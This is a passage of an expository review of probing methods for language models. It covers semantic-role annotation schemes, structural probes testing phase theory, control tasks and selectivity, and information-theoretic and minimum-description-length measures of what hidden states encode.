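Kuznetsov and Gurevych used text that already had all three kinds of label, so that the sentences were the same and only the labels changed. The English data contained 23,900 verb-argument pairs, with 5 PropBank labels, 23 VerbNet labels and 189 FrameNet labels. They also had a smaller German set of 5,500 pairs. Their linear probe predicted the role from the vectors of the verb and the argument in multilingual BERT. Instead of choosing one layer, it learned a weighted mixture:

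h_mix = γ(w_0 h_0 + w_1 h_1 + … + w_12 h_12)

Here h_0 is the starting vector, h_1 to h_12 are the hidden states of the 12 layers, and γ is a scaling factor. The weights w are positive and sum to one, so they show which layers the probe draws on most. The probe learned one set of weights for the verb and another for its argument.

In English, accuracy was 96 percent for PropBank, 94 for VerbNet and 92 for FrameNet. For the argument, all three probes drew mostly on the layers that a probe for dependency types also used. For the verb, the PropBank probe used those layers again, but the VerbNet and FrameNet probes used lower layers, where probes for the identity of a word get most of their information.

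Each scheme would thus give a different answer about the layer at which BERT works out semantic roles. BERT's hidden states were the same in every case, so the difference came from the information that the labels required. To tell a Buyer from a Seller, for example, the probe needs information about which verb is used, and that is easy to find in the lower layers.

Even labels with the same name can differ. German PropBank labels behaved like those of VerbNet and FrameNet, which Kuznetsov and Gurevych traced to how the German labels were made. The German corpus began with FrameNet annotation, which others later converted semi-automatically to PropBank's numbers. The numbers are therefore consistent within each FrameNet situation instead of across all verbs. Readers could not tell this from a paper that reported only "PropBank roles".

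Some theories replace role labels with ratings of each participant on properties such as whether it acts deliberately or can feel. Kuznetsov and Gurevych trained a probe for each of 11 such properties and could predict some of them reasonably well. The probes that used the same layers as dependencies were, with few exceptions, those for properties typical of agents, which tend to be subjects in English. So one can describe the same hidden states with some success using either roles or graded properties.

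Kuznetsov's doctoral thesis, *The Role of Linguistics in Probing Task Design* (2021), extends this work and adds that simple probes amplify conceptual mismatches between a model and a linguistic resource. A linear probe can do little to translate what the model encodes into the resource's categories, so its score is more sensitive to the choice of theory than a more complex probe's would be.

### Different things called syntax

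Kulmizev and Nivre argue that the confusion goes beyond annotation schemes, because studies of "syntax" in language models often examine different things. They distinguish syntactic structure, the abstract hierarchy that constrains how word meanings combine, from coding properties, the visible features that partly express it, such as word order, function words and inflection. English marks the subject mainly by its position, whereas Finnish uses the noun's ending, though the underlying structure may be much the same.

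Agreement tests concern a coding property. A model that chooses "rattle" over "rattles" after "The keys to the cabinet" shows sensitivity to one relation between a subject and its verb. English agreement is usually a choice between two forms, so guessing is right half the time, whereas a Basque verb can agree with several of its arguments at once. Kulmizev and Nivre argue that success on English agreement is therefore not enough to show that a model has learned a grammar.

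The same caution applies to failures. Several studies scrambled the words of a text and found that models lost little accuracy on tests of language understanding. This shows only that a model can manage a particular task without one coding property, word order. It doesn't show that the model ignores syntax, since people can often work out a scrambled sentence too. In "chases the cats the dog", the singular verb indicates that the dog is doing the chasing.

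This helps explain how researchers could report at about the same time that language models had mastered syntax and that they barely used it, since the claims were often about different things. A structural probe trained on UD tests whether distances between hidden states can reproduce one analysis of a sentence's hierarchy, not whether the model handles agreement or syntax in general. Kulmizev and Nivre warn against treating such analyses as if they were linguistic data.

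### Sentences that dependency trees cannot tell apart

Newer studies train a probe on distances in dependency trees, then test it on sentences whose dependency distances are identical but whose trees differ under another theory of grammar. If the probe's distances differ in the direction the other theory predicts, the hidden states may contain structure that the dependency trees leave out.

Kennedy (2025), in *Evidence of Generative Syntax in Large Language Models*, used pairs such as "They seemed to annoy him" and "They wanted to annoy him". The sentences look alike, but the second attributes a desire to the subject, while the first attributes only the annoying. You can say "It seemed that they annoyed him", with an empty "it", but not "It wanted that they annoyed him". Linguists call verbs like "seem" raising verbs and verbs like "want" control verbs.

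Generative grammar, the tradition that includes Merge and Move, gives the two sentences different trees. On the account Kennedy adopts, "want" takes a larger clause than "seem" does, with an extra layer of structure above "to" and an unpronounced subject inside. The path from "they" to anything in the lower clause should therefore be longer after "wanted". The dependency trees have no such layer, and the distances are the same in both sentences.

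Kennedy generated 33,120 sentences from six verbs of each type and probed eight models, two sizes each of BERT, RoBERTa, GPT-2 and Qwen2.5. Like Hewitt and Manning, she trained the probes on dependency trees from the Penn Treebank. For each model she used the layer from which the probe recovered those trees best. She discarded a word pair when the probe misparsed the relevant links, which left about 935,000 distances.

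| Word pair | Dependency distance | Mean after control verbs ("wanted") | Mean after raising verbs ("seemed") |
|---|---|---|---|
| they – annoy | 2 | 2.04 | 1.82 |
| they – to | 3 | 2.86 | 2.74 |
| they – him | 3 | 2.98 | 2.76 |
| annoy – him | 1 | 1.50 | 1.50 |

The first three distances were longer after control verbs, as the theory predicts. The last pair lies entirely within the lower clause and served as a check. Its distance did not differ significantly between the two types of verb. The effect for "to" was the weakest, and when Kennedy analysed the models separately, it was significant in only two of the eight. This is a problem for the theory, because the extra layer is above "to" and should lengthen the path to it as well. Kennedy knows of no theory that would predict the exception and suspects that it arises because "to" has hardly any meaning.

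Meaning could also explain the result. With "seemed", whoever "they" refers to takes part only in the annoying, but with "wanted", they take part in both the wanting and the annoying. If the hidden states reflect who takes part in what, "they" might well be closer to "annoy" in the first case. This might even explain the exception, since "to" doesn't refer to a participant. Kennedy acknowledges that the result could come from meaning and replies that nobody should expect to separate syntax from semantics completely. That is a reasonable view of language, but it makes the result much weaker evidence for the extra layer in particular.

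### Questions with "what" in 13 models

Kennedy had also tried the method on questions with "what", and *Probing LLMs for Syntactic Structure Beyond Universal Dependencies*, by Yuanhao Chen and Peter Chin (May 2026), takes this much further. It compares three kinds of question:

- What did she see him eat?
- What did she expect him to eat?
- What did she think he ate?

In each of them, "what" is the thing eaten, although it stands at the front. Phase theory, a branch of generative grammar, holds that speakers' grammars build sentences in chunks called phases. Once a phase is complete, later operations can reach its edge but not its interior. So "what" has to stop at the edge of each phase it leaves on its way to the front.

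A phase here is either a full clause or, roughly, a verb phrase together with its subject. The main clause contributes one boundary in all three questions. Chen and Chin adopt an analysis in which "him eat" is too small to add another, though some linguists dispute this. "Him to eat" adds one boundary and "he ate" adds two, so "what" crosses one boundary in the question with "him eat", two in the one with "him to eat" and three in the one with "he ate".

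Chen and Chin used an English UD treebank to train structural probes for every layer of 13 Gemma, Llama, Mistral and Qwen models with 1 to 27 billion parameters. They then measured two distances in 1,000 sets of three questions. By their count, "what" and the pronoun are always two links apart under UD, and the pronoun and the lower verb are always one. They used the "see him eat" question in each set as the baseline for the other two.

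| Question | Phase boundaries crossed | From "what" to the pronoun | From the pronoun to the lower verb |
|---|---|---|---|
| see him eat | 1 | baseline | baseline |
| expect him to eat | 2 | farther in 10 of 13 models | farther in all 13 |
| think he ate | 3 | farther in all 13 | closer in all 13 |

The main result is the reversal of sign in the last column. The pronoun and verb are farther apart in "him to eat" than in "him eat", but closer together in "he ate" than in "him eat". Each effect holds at most layers in every model. The differences are typically 0.1 to 0.3, which is small compared with baseline distances of around 2 to 3.

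Word position can't explain the reversal. In the infinitive, "to" separates the pronoun from the verb, which might increase the distance between them, but the two words are adjacent in both "him eat" and "he ate". The idea that more structure always means more distance can't explain it either, because "he ate" has the most structure and the shortest distance.

Chen and Chin also considered whether the meaning of the main verb was responsible, since "think" and "expect" differ in more than grammar. In a control experiment, they used "expect" in both sentences: "What did she expect he ate?" and "What did she expect him to eat?" The infinitive still had the longer distance in all 13 models. But in four models, the distance in the finite clause "he ate" was slightly longer than the baseline instead of shorter. Chen and Chin suggest that "expect" is a less typical verb for this kind of clause,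 and they may be right. The control supports the order of the two clause types, but not the claim that the finite clause is always below the baseline and the infinitive always above it.

#### Changing the verb inside the model

"He ate" also differs from "him to eat" on the surface, because the pronoun has its subject form and the verb is in the past tense. To deal with such cues, Chen and Chin used activation patching, which replaces a hidden state from one sentence with the corresponding one from another. They ran a model on a question with "expect him to eat" and, at an early layer, replaced the hidden state of "expect" with that of a verb like "think" from a matching question. The words of the question stayed the same. They then ran the later layers and measured the two distances again.

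If the model now processes the lower clause more like a full clause, phase theory as they apply it predicts that "what" and the pronoun will move apart while the pronoun and the lower verb move together. Swapping the verbs in the other direction should reverse both changes. That makes four predictions per model, and all four held in 8 of the 13 models. In three more models, both predictions held for one direction of the swap but not for the other. Replacing a verb with another of the same class produced smaller changes in no consistent direction.

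In the other two models, Gemma-3-1B and Qwen2.5-7B, the distance from "what" to the pronoun changed in the wrong direction both times. Chen and Chin have no principled explanation for why particular models depart from the pattern. They also took the largest significant change within a narrow band of layers, because the effect was concentrated there, so the count of eight describes those layers and not the whole network.

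Even so, surface cues in the lower clause can't easily explain the patching result, since they never changed. The main verb affects how the model computes the vectors of later words, and it affects two pairs of words in opposite ways. Chen and Chin leave open whether any of this affects which words the model predicts.

#### Phases, or just clauses?

The results show fairly clearly that the hidden states reflect some clause structure that UD distances don't capture. It is less clear that this structure consists of phases.

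Phase theory restricts which grammatical operations can reach into a completed chunk, but it does not predict distances between vectors. Chen and Chin therefore add the assumption that words in the same phase are closer together than their positions in the tree would suggest, which they call phase-internal cohesion. In "him to eat", a phase boundary separates the pronoun from the verb and pushes them apart. "He ate" has the same boundary, but both words also belong to one full clause, which pulls them together. To get the right sign, the pull has to be stronger than the push. Phase theory does not determine their relative strength, so if "he ate" had come out farther apart than the baseline, a weaker pull could have explained that too. Chen and Chin present cohesion as one possible account and treat the reversal as the firmer claim.

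A much less specific theory would explain a good deal of the data. Traditional grammar also distinguishes a full clause with tense, such as "he ate", from a reduced one, such as "him to eat". Universal Dependencies (UD) does too, but it marks the difference in the type of link that joins the clause to the main verb, and the structural probe doesn't use link types. So UD distances alone don't explain the result, though UD with its link types might.

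The labels may not be quite constant either. Chen and Chin checked the distances with an automatic parser and found the same distance between pronoun and verb across all three questions in 98.8 percent of the sets. But that parser uses a Stanford-style scheme, while the probes learned from a UD treebank. UD's guidelines generally treat "him" in "expect him to eat" as the object of "expect", which would put it two links from "eat", whereas "he" is one link from "ate". Chen and Chin note that an analysis of this kind would lengthen the distance. If the treebank followed it, some of the gap between the two clause types came from the probe's training labels. That wouldn't explain why "what" is farthest from the pronoun in "think he ate", because on that analysis the path between them is shorter in the full clause than in the infinitive.

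These studies draw their conclusions from the probe's errors, because a perfect probe would give equal distances whenever the dependency trees do. The agreement among 13 models shows that the errors aren't random. But any difference between the sentences that affects the directions the probe reads can change the distances, whether it is a difference in phase, clause type or meaning. To favour phase theory in particular, an experiment would need sentences for which phases and a simple distinction between full and reduced clauses predict different results. Chen and Chin suggest testing languages in which verb movement or case marking gives independent evidence of where the phases are.

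### Structure without imported labels

If every annotation scheme assumes a theory of grammar, one alternative is to use no labels. Perturbed masking is an attempt to extract trees from BERT without training a probe. BERT learned by filling in masked words, so it can process a sentence in which placeholders replace some of the words. To measure how much "keys" influences "rattle", the experimenter masks "rattle" and records BERT's vector at that position, then masks "keys" as well and records the vector at the same position again. A larger distance between the two vectors means a greater influence. Repeating this for every pair of words gives a table of influences, and a standard algorithm builds the tree that best fits the table.

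Niu, Lu and colleagues (2022) found it appealing to sample trees directly from BERT, after many studies that had tested only particular constructions. They note that the sampled trees beat a baseline that always branches to the right. This is a fairly modest achievement, because the baseline ignores what the words are.

Buder-Gröndahl (2024), in *What does parameter-free probing really uncover?*, compared UD with the structures that perturbed masking yields for English. They differed in several major ways that did not correspond to anything in linguistic theory. If the only difference had been that prepositions were heads, for example, one could have concluded that BERT followed SUD. Buder-Gröndahl found no such alternative and asked whether human grammar was the right analogy for BERT.

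Perturbed masking still relies on some assumptions. The algorithm returns a tree for any table of numbers, even a random one, so getting a tree is no evidence that BERT builds trees. Hiding "keys" also removes its meaning along with its grammatical function. Two words may influence each other strongly because they often occur together, even if neither is the head of the other. A mismatch with UD could therefore mean that BERT has an unfamiliar grammar, that it has no grammar, or that the measure mixes grammar with other things.

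Michael, Botha and Tenney (2020), in *Asking without Telling*, took a middle course. They gave the probe only a yes-or-no task, such as whether two words are linked in a dependency tree, and let it invent types of link for itself. The probe computes a vector v from the words' hidden states and gives it a score for each of 32 unnamed classes. The probability of "yes" is

P(yes) = S / (1 + S), where S = e^(W_1 v) + … + e^(W_32 v)

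Each W is a row of learned weights for one class, as in an ordinary linear probe. One high score makes S large, so a correct "yes" lowers the training loss no matter which class produced it. Two other terms in the training objective push the probe toward using many classes overall but assigning each example clearly to one. After training, the experimenters compare the classes with human labels that the probe never received.

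Some of the human categories reappeared among the classes found in the models. On a scale from 0 to 1, agreement with the human labels was 0.81 for people in ELMo and 0.70 for dates in BERT, but close to 0 for laws and languages. Human annotators had separated ordinal numbers such as "third" from cardinal numbers such as "three", but the classes in both models separated small numbers from large ones, with the boundary at about seven.

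An ordinary probe trained on UD's dependency types reproduced them in BERT-large with a score of 0.84. When the probe formed its own classes, they matched UD's types at only 0.19, compared with 0.11 for a baseline that used BERT's vectors before context is added. These classes did show some familiar groupings. For example, subjects and objects tended to fall together as arguments of the verb. For semantic roles, the probe split PropBank's main numbered roles into finer classes, which makes sense because a number such as Arg1 means different things with different verbs.

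So a probe can learn to reproduce UD's types very well from hidden states that don't obviously fall into those types. Michael and colleagues describe their test as having high specificity but low power. When it recovers a familiar category, that is strong evidence that the category is prominent in the hidden states, but it can easily miss categories that are present, so the low score doesn't prove that BERT lacks UD's types. The yes-or-no task also still depends on UD for which pairs of words count as linked.

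### Another grammar, or the wrong comparison

The mismatches could mean that language models have their own grammar, which partly overlaps with ours. The consistent effects of clause type across 13 models would then be partial evidence of that grammar. But this idea explains the mismatches only if somebody writes down the grammar and uses it to predict something new, such as which sentences a model will get wrong. Without a successful prediction, we can't tell whether a tree extracted from BERT that fits no known theory is a discovery or an artefact.

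The other reading is that it is a mistake to look for a grammar in a network trained to predict words. This fits the odd structures from perturbed masking, but it does not easily explain the cases where hidden states match distinctions that linguists drew for independent reasons. A defender could answer that English text marks many of these distinctions through verb choice, pronoun form and tense, so a good word predictor has to track them whether or not it has anything like a grammar.

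Another possibility seems to fit the evidence better than either. Hidden states may contain enough information to reconstruct several schemes without being organised according to any one of them. That would explain why parsers built on BERT learn UD and SUD equally well, and why a linear probe can predict PropBank, VerbNet and FrameNet roles with over 90 percent accuracy from the same English sentences. If so, a high score under UD is hardly any evidence against SUD, and probing alone can't establish that a model has "subjects" in one theory's sense rather than another's. It can establish that the hidden states distinguish the words labelled as subjects in UD from other words. When two schemes label the same words as subjects, this finding doesn't depend on which scheme supplied the labels.

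## What it means for information to be in a vector

Suppose a probe assigns the right part of speech to 97 percent of the words in new sentences. Under the third premise, this success is due to the hidden states. But the probe was trained on hundreds of thousands of labelled words, and it may have learned much of the task from them. Stanford NLP's *Designing and Interpreting Probes* points out that when a neural network learns to name the objects in photographs, we don't conclude that the camera learned to classify images.

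### Labels that only the probe can learn

In *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, Hewitt and Liang (2019) proposed a way to measure how much a probe can learn by itself. Alongside the real task, they trained the same kind of probe on a control task, in which each distinct word gets a random label and keeps it in every sentence. "Keys" might always be labeled a preposition, for example, and "rattle" a number. The language model can't have learned these labels, because the experimenters made them up. To predict them, the probe has to identify the word from its hidden state and learn which label goes with it.

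A probe's selectivity is its accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the control task. Hewitt and Liang measured it on ELMo's first contextual layer, using about 40,000 training sentences from the Penn Treebank. One real task was to label each word with one of 45 parts of speech. Another was to find each word's head. The control task for finding heads randomly assigned each word one of three rules: its head is the word itself, the first word of the sentence or the last word.

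| Task and probe | Real labels (%) | Random labels (%) | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Part of speech, linear | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 |
| Part of speech, one hidden layer of 1,000 units | 97.3 | 92.8 | 4.5 |
| Part of speech, one hidden layer of 10 units | 97.2 | 80.6 | 16.6 |
| Head, bilinear | 89.0 | 82.4 | 6.6 |
| Head, one hidden layer of 1,000 units | 92.3 | 93.0 | −0.7 |
| Head, two hidden layers of 1,000 units | 93.9 | 92.0 | 1.9 |

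(A bilinear probe scores a pair of words by multiplying their two vectors through a single table of weights.)

For parts of speech, the probe with 1,000 hidden units beats the linear probe by only 0.1 points on the real labels, but by 21.6 points on the random ones. Its extra capacity mostly helps it memorise, though even the linear probe memorises a good deal. Cutting the hidden layer to 10 units barely lowers accuracy on the real task, so probes with hundreds of units, which were common at the time, were much larger than necessary.

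Selectivity can also change how we compare layers. The linear probe was more accurate on ELMo's first contextual layer than on its second (97.2 percent versus 96.6), but less selective (26.0 versus 31.4), so the higher accuracy may not mean that the first layer represents parts of speech better. Hewitt and Liang suggest that words are easier to identify from the first layer, and that the probe may be using their identities to work out the part of speech. Their experiment doesn't confirm this alternative explanation.

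Low selectivity shows only that a probe could have reached a high score by memorising. Success on random labels can also depend on the hidden states as well as the probe. In the figures above, the same linear probe got 71.2 percent of the random labels right on the first layer and 65.2 percent on the second. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) reports a similar problem with a probe that works by prompting the model. That probe scored 74.48 percent on random labels, which would make it the least selective in the comparison, but another of the paper's tests suggested the opposite. The paper therefore questions the assumption that random labels keep the hidden states from contributing to the score.

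A control task also detects only the shortcut it was designed for. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) trains probes to predict whether a hidden state from a model's written-out reasoning will recover the right answer when patched into another run. Early states succeed more often than late ones, so a probe could do well by detecting a state's position. The control therefore shuffles the real labels among states at the same position. A control that gave each word a random label would have missed this shortcut. All 50 probes at the layers the paper focuses on beat the position control. On a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, the average margin was about 0.28 in a LLaMA model and 0.26 in a Qwen model.

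### The case for the strongest probe

*Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues, 2020) objected to penalising probes for memorisation at all. The best way to solve a control task is simply to memorise each word's label and guess the most common label for new words. Choosing probes for high selectivity means choosing probes that are bad at memorising. But knowing a language involves memorising a great deal, including which words are nouns.

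Their main argument goes deeper and concludes that it makes no difference whether a probe "learned the task" or "found the structure". It begins with a definition. When researchers ask how much a hidden state reveals about a label, Pimentel and colleagues say, the natural quantity is mutual information. If T is the label and R is the hidden state, this is

I(T; R) = H(T) − H(T | R)

H(T) is the entropy of the label, which measures how uncertain we are before seeing the hidden state. H(T | R) is the uncertainty that remains afterwards. Both are in bits. If singular and plural subjects are equally common, grammatical number has an entropy of 1 bit.

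Nobody can calculate H(T | R) directly, because that would require the true probability of each label given each hidden state. A probe provides an estimate. Its cross-entropy loss is the average of −log₂ p, where p is the probability it gave to the correct label. This loss is never below H(T | R), since no probe can be less uncertain, on average, than the hidden state permits. It follows that

I(T; R) ≥ H(T) − loss

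Suppose the label has 1 bit of entropy and the probe's loss is 0.2 bits, which it would get by always giving the correct label a probability of about 87 percent. The hidden state then carries at least 1 − 0.2 = 0.8 bits about number. If a larger probe gets the loss down to 0.1 bits on the same hidden states, they carry at least 0.9 bits. The information didn't grow when the experimenter changed probes, so the larger probe simply gave a better estimate. For English parts of speech, Pimentel and colleagues put the entropy at 3.61 bits and got a loss of 0.23 on multilingual BERT, so its hidden states carry roughly 3.4 bits or more. (The bound strictly applies to the average loss over all text, which a test set only approximates.)

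If the goal is to estimate mutual information, the best probe is the one with the lowest loss, however complex it is. A probe's loss gives a lower bound on the mutual information, and keeping the probe simple, as some advise, can only loosen that bound.

### Why every model would then encode grammar

The argument has a further consequence, which Pimentel and colleagues call stunning. A theorem called the data-processing inequality says that calculating something from data can't add information about anything else. For a sentence S and any function f,

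I(T; f(S)) ≤ I(T; S)

A language model computes its hidden states from the sentence, so they can't contain more information about the sentence's grammar than the sentence itself does. If different sentences always produce different hidden states, one could in principle recover the sentence from them, so they contain just as much information about its grammar. We know this before training any probe.

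Pimentel and colleagues assumed that hidden states are unique in this way. They argued that a coincidence would be extraordinarily unlikely because there are countably many sentences but uncountably many possible vectors. In *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible*, Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues (2025) later proved a version of the assumption for GPT-type models. Under standard conditions, two different inputs give different hidden states at the last token with probability one. They also compared the states for 100,000 texts, about five billion pairs, and found no two alike in any model they tested. Their algorithm reconstructed 100 inputs to GPT-2 Small, each 20 tokens long, from the hidden states at one layer without error. It works from left to right, trying candidate tokens until one produces the observed state.

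The proof does not cover BERT, and in a GPT-type model a hidden state can identify only the words up to its own position. Within those limits, the assumption seems safe. *Recovering Input Text from Hidden States* (2026) treats the hidden states as determining a single correct text, so the remaining problem is to compute it efficiently.

If information means mutual information, a model can encode grammar without learning anything. The proof by Nikolaou and colleagues covers models at random initialisation, before they have processed any text, so an untrained model carries exactly as much information about subjects and verbs as a trained one. A list that gave every sentence an arbitrary serial number would carry the same amount. Pimentel and colleagues accept this and conclude that a perfect probe would give insight into language, such as how much a word's context reveals about its part of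 speech, but not into the hidden states.

Pimentel and colleagues' own experiments suggest that real probes measure something other than the information in a vector. They compared multilingual BERT with fastText, which gives each word the same vector in every context, in eleven languages. A hidden state that identifies the whole sentence must carry at least as much information as a vector that depends only on the word. Yet for parts of speech, the estimate for BERT was higher in only five languages, and in Turkish it was 0.13 bits lower. They attribute these impossible results to the difficulty of learning from a finite training set, even though they had trained 50 deep probes for each estimate and kept the best.

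A formula in *An information theoretic view on selecting linguistic probes* (2020), by Zhu and Rudzicz, helps to explain what is going on. It splits the loss into three parts:

loss = H(T) − I(T; R) + the probe's error

The entropy of the label is the same at every layer. If hidden states identify the sentence, the mutual information is also the same at every layer that takes in the context. So when a probe does better at layer 7 than at layer 12, the whole difference must come from the last term, meaning that the label was easier for the probe to learn from layer 7. Pimentel and colleagues treat this term as an estimation error to be minimised, but it is the only one of the three that differs between layers, or between a trained model and an untrained one.

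### Making ease of extraction precise

Pimentel and colleagues acknowledged that BERT might make grammar easier to extract and urged others to define ease of extraction more rigorously. Several researchers did so at about the same time or soon afterwards.

#### Information that a given reader can use

Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, start from intercepted messages in code. By Shannon's definition, the encrypted messages carry full information about the enemy's plans, because someone with unlimited computing power could decrypt them. To everyone else they are useless. Xu and colleagues therefore define information relative to a family V of functions that the reader can compute:

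I_V(R → T) = H_V(T) − H_V(T | R)

Here H_V(T | R) is the lowest average loss that any function in V can achieve when it reads R, and H_V(T) is the lowest without R. The result is ordinary mutual information if V contains every possible function, but it measures only what a linear probe could extract if V is limited to linear probes.

Under this definition, calculation can create information. Suppose a vector has two numbers, each 1 or −1 at random, and a subject is plural when they match. Together the numbers determine the label, so the mutual information is 1 bit. But no weighted sum of them predicts the label better than chance, so a linear reader can use 0 bits. If the next layer multiplies the two numbers, the product is 1 for plurals and −1 for singulars, and the same linear reader can now use the full bit, although the mutual information hasn't changed. In the words of *Data Checklist*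 (2024), such a feature can only "make existing information more usable".

Hewitt, Ethayarajh and colleagues (2021) apply this to the dispute in *Conditional probing*. They agree that the data-processing inequality holds, but conclude that estimating mutual information was never the goal of probing. The family V is then a hypothesis about the form in which a model encodes a property, and so a linking assumption like the one behind the structural probe. As a result, no single number measures how much information is in a vector, because a linear probe and a deep network will get different but equally correct answers from the same hidden state.

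#### The length of a message

In *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length*, Voita and Titov (2020) measure the effort it takes to reach a given accuracy. They imagine that Alice and Bob both have the hidden states, but only Alice has the labels, and she wants to send the labels to Bob in as few bits as possible. If the labels follow a simple pattern in the hidden states, she can use that pattern to shorten the message.

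In their online code, Alice sends a small batch of labels uncompressed. She and the receiver train the same probe on that batch, and Alice uses its predictions to compress the next one. They retrain on everything sent so far before each new batch. Suppose there are 1,000 labels for number and she sends the first 100 at 1 bit each. If the probe's average loss on the other 900 is 0.2 bits, they take 180 bits, and the whole message takes 280. If the pattern is harder to learn and the average loss is 0.7 bits, the total is 730. Probes trained on all 1,000 labels might be equally accurate in both cases, but the message is longer when the probe learns more slowly. An alternative code includes the probe itself in the message, so a more complicated probe makes the message longer.

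Voita and Titov tested this on the tasks of Hewitt and Liang, using a large probe with two hidden layers. On ELMo's word vectors before any context, the probe scored higher on random labels (96.3 percent) than on real parts of speech (93.7 percent). This is as expected, since a word's random label never depends on context and its part of speech sometimes does. Judged by accuracy, then, these vectors encode random labels better than parts of speech. But the online code needed 302,000 bits for the random labels and only 173,000 for the real ones. The gap was much wider at the first contextual layer, with 515,000 bits against 96,000. Voita and Titov tried ten probe designs on the word vectors. Code length ranked the two tasks correctly for all ten, while accuracy got the order wrong for eight.

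The method also separates trained models from untrained ones. Using a different corpus, Voita and Titov compared ELMo's first contextual layer with the same layer given random weights. Accuracy on parts of speech was 97.8 percent for the trained layer and 95.7 percent for the random one, and the codes took 192,000 and 294,000 bits respectively. On the mutual-information account, the two layers should carry the same information about grammar, so the difference in code length reflects how much training has organised that information.

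#### Accuracy against complexity

*Pareto Probing* (Pimentel, Saphra and colleagues, 2020) proposes reporting a probe's accuracy and complexity together, arguing that either measure is easy to game alone. The most accurate probe tells us mostly about the sentence, as shown earlier. The simplest probes do best on vectors that give every word its own dimension, because these probes can use little more than the word's identity, and such vectors make that identity trivial to read. A lookup table built from the training labels already gets 86 percent of English parts of speech right.

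Pimentel and colleagues therefore train many probes and keep those that no other probe beats on both accuracy and simplicity. These form a curve, and the area under it serves as a summary score. For part-of-speech labelling in Basque, Finnish and Turkish, probes on fixed word vectors were more accurate than probes on BERT at every level of complexity, as measured by the size of a linear probe's weights. BERT did better when the task was to recover a whole dependency tree, which requires more than knowing the words. In English, it scored 0.57 and fastText scored 0.40. Pimentel and colleagues conclude that part-of-speech labelling is too easy to show what a model has added.

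All of these measures still depend on choices. Pareto probing needs a definition of complexity, and the length of a message that includes the probe depends on which probes Alice and Bob agreed in advance to treat as simple. But these choices are explicit and, unlike mutual information, the measures can give different results for trained and untrained models. Some of the rival methods may also be more similar than they seem. According to *Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026), Zhu and Rudzicz showed that selectivity and the information gain over a baseline are nearly equivalent when both are measured in loss and the randomisation is ideal.

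The third premise, "the information is in the hidden states," therefore needs rewording, because it is true of nearly any model and any property of the text. A more useful claim is that a specified kind of probe can extract a property more easily from these hidden states than from a specified alternative, such as word vectors or an untrained model. *Before the Choice* (2026) defines finding something in a model partly by comparison with what one could reconstruct from the input.

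### Could the probe work from neighbouring words?

Even when a probe extracts information easily, the extraction may not involve grammar. Many researchers assumed that a probe that receives one word's hidden state at a time can't parse, since it has no access to the other words. In *Classifier Probes May Just Learn from Linear Context Features*, Kunz and Kuhlmann (2020) tested this assumption by training probes to predict a word's neighbours from its hidden state alone. The probes had one hidden layer of 64 units and 8,282 possible output words.

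A probe using vectors from BERT's third layer identified the next word correctly 62.3 percent of the time. The best result for the previous word was 51.2 percent. Accuracy fell to 24.2 percent for words two places away and 14.7 percent for words three places away. At the layer before BERT adds any context, accuracy was between 6 and 12 percent for all these positions. Kunz and Kuhlmann regard their figures as conservative because predicting "keys" when the word is "key" counts as an error, even though the probe may have recovered enough information for many grammatical tasks.

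This suggests the context-only hypothesis, that the probe uses only the identities of the neighbouring words. If the hidden state for "rattle" reveals that the previous word is "the", the probe can learn from its labelled examples that "rattle" is a noun there, without getting any of the grammar from the model.

Kunz and Kuhlmann argue that none of the usual baselines can rule this out. Random word vectors and random labels test only how well a probe memorises. Barez and colleagues say that high selectivity indicates that the hidden states encode the property, but a probe that relied on neighbouring words would also be selective, because those words help it predict real labels but not random ones. Word vectors without context contain no information about the neighbours, so beating them shows only that context helps. An untrained network is a stronger baseline because it does mix in the neighbours,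 but a trained model may beat it just by preserving them in a form that is easier for the probe to use. Using a smaller probe or fewer examples doesn't settle the matter either, because there is no theory of how small is too small to learn the task.

The hypothesis also suggests another explanation for a well-known pattern. Several studies found that probes for parts of speech do best at lower layers and probes for larger structures do best in the middle layers, as if the model analyzed a sentence in the order a linguist might. In BERT, neighboring words are most readable at layers 2 and 3, and more distant words in the middle layers, so the pattern might only reflect where the words each probe needs are most readable.

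It is less clear how far this explanation extends. It works well for parts of speech, which adjacent words often determine. It is less plausible for links between distant words, because the probes could name a word three places away only about one time in seven. But structural probes are also less accurate on those links, so their overall scores don't refute the explanation. And if a hidden state records that the previous word is a determiner but not which one, that information is already partly grammatical. Kunz and Kuhlmann describe a continuum between learning a task from scratch and reading off a finished analysis, and say there is no satisfactory way to tell which one a probe has done.

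The hypothesis is about what the probe learns from useful information in the hidden state. The probe might have learned some other property that correlates with the category, but that is a separate problem, which falls under the fourth premise.

### What a failed probe shows

Successful probes are hard to interpret, so failed ones might be more useful. Marro takes a failed probe as a strong sign that the model didn't perform the computation. In the studies of meaning that Marro reviewed, probes did well on concepts and semantic roles, scoring above 90 out of 100 in some studies, but poorly on several properties of whole propositions. They scored below 60 on one of these properties, monotonicity, which is whether a statement stays true when a word is swapped for a more general one.

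In one respect, however, a probe's success is more informative than its failure. If a probe succeeds on new sentences, at least one function of its kind can predict the property, whereas failure shows only that training didn't find such a function. And if the hidden states identify the text, failure can't show that the information is missing, as Nikolaou and colleagues point out. At most it shows that the information is hard to extract, and even that conclusion can be wrong for several reasons.

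One is a non-linear code. In the example with two numbers whose product gives the label, a linear probe would score no better than chance at one layer and perfectly at the next. Hewitt and Liang's bilinear probe reached 89.0 percent on the task of finding heads, and their probe with two hidden layers reached 93.9 percent. They conclude that some information about trees isn't available to a bilinear function. But the larger probe also learned 92.0 percent of the random rules, so it may have learned to find some of the heads instead of reading them from the vectors. *Excess Separability* (2026) accordingly treats a negative result from a linear probe as weak evidence of absence that applies only to linear decoding at the chosen point in the model.

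Scarce training data can even reverse a comparison between layers. Kunz and Kuhlmann trained probes for dependency types on between 64 and 4,096 examples. With up to 1,024, the probes did better on BERT's context-free word vectors than on its sixth layer, but with more, they did better on the sixth layer. Someone who stopped at 1,000 would have concluded that six layers of processing had made the grammar harder to find. Kunz and Kuhlmann think that probes learn easy clues first, such as the word "the", and that these are clearest before the model mixes in context. Vector length also mattered. When they doubled the length of ELMo's context-free vectors by repeating the same numbers, probes trained on little data improved enough to do better on these vectors than on ELMo's first contextual layer.

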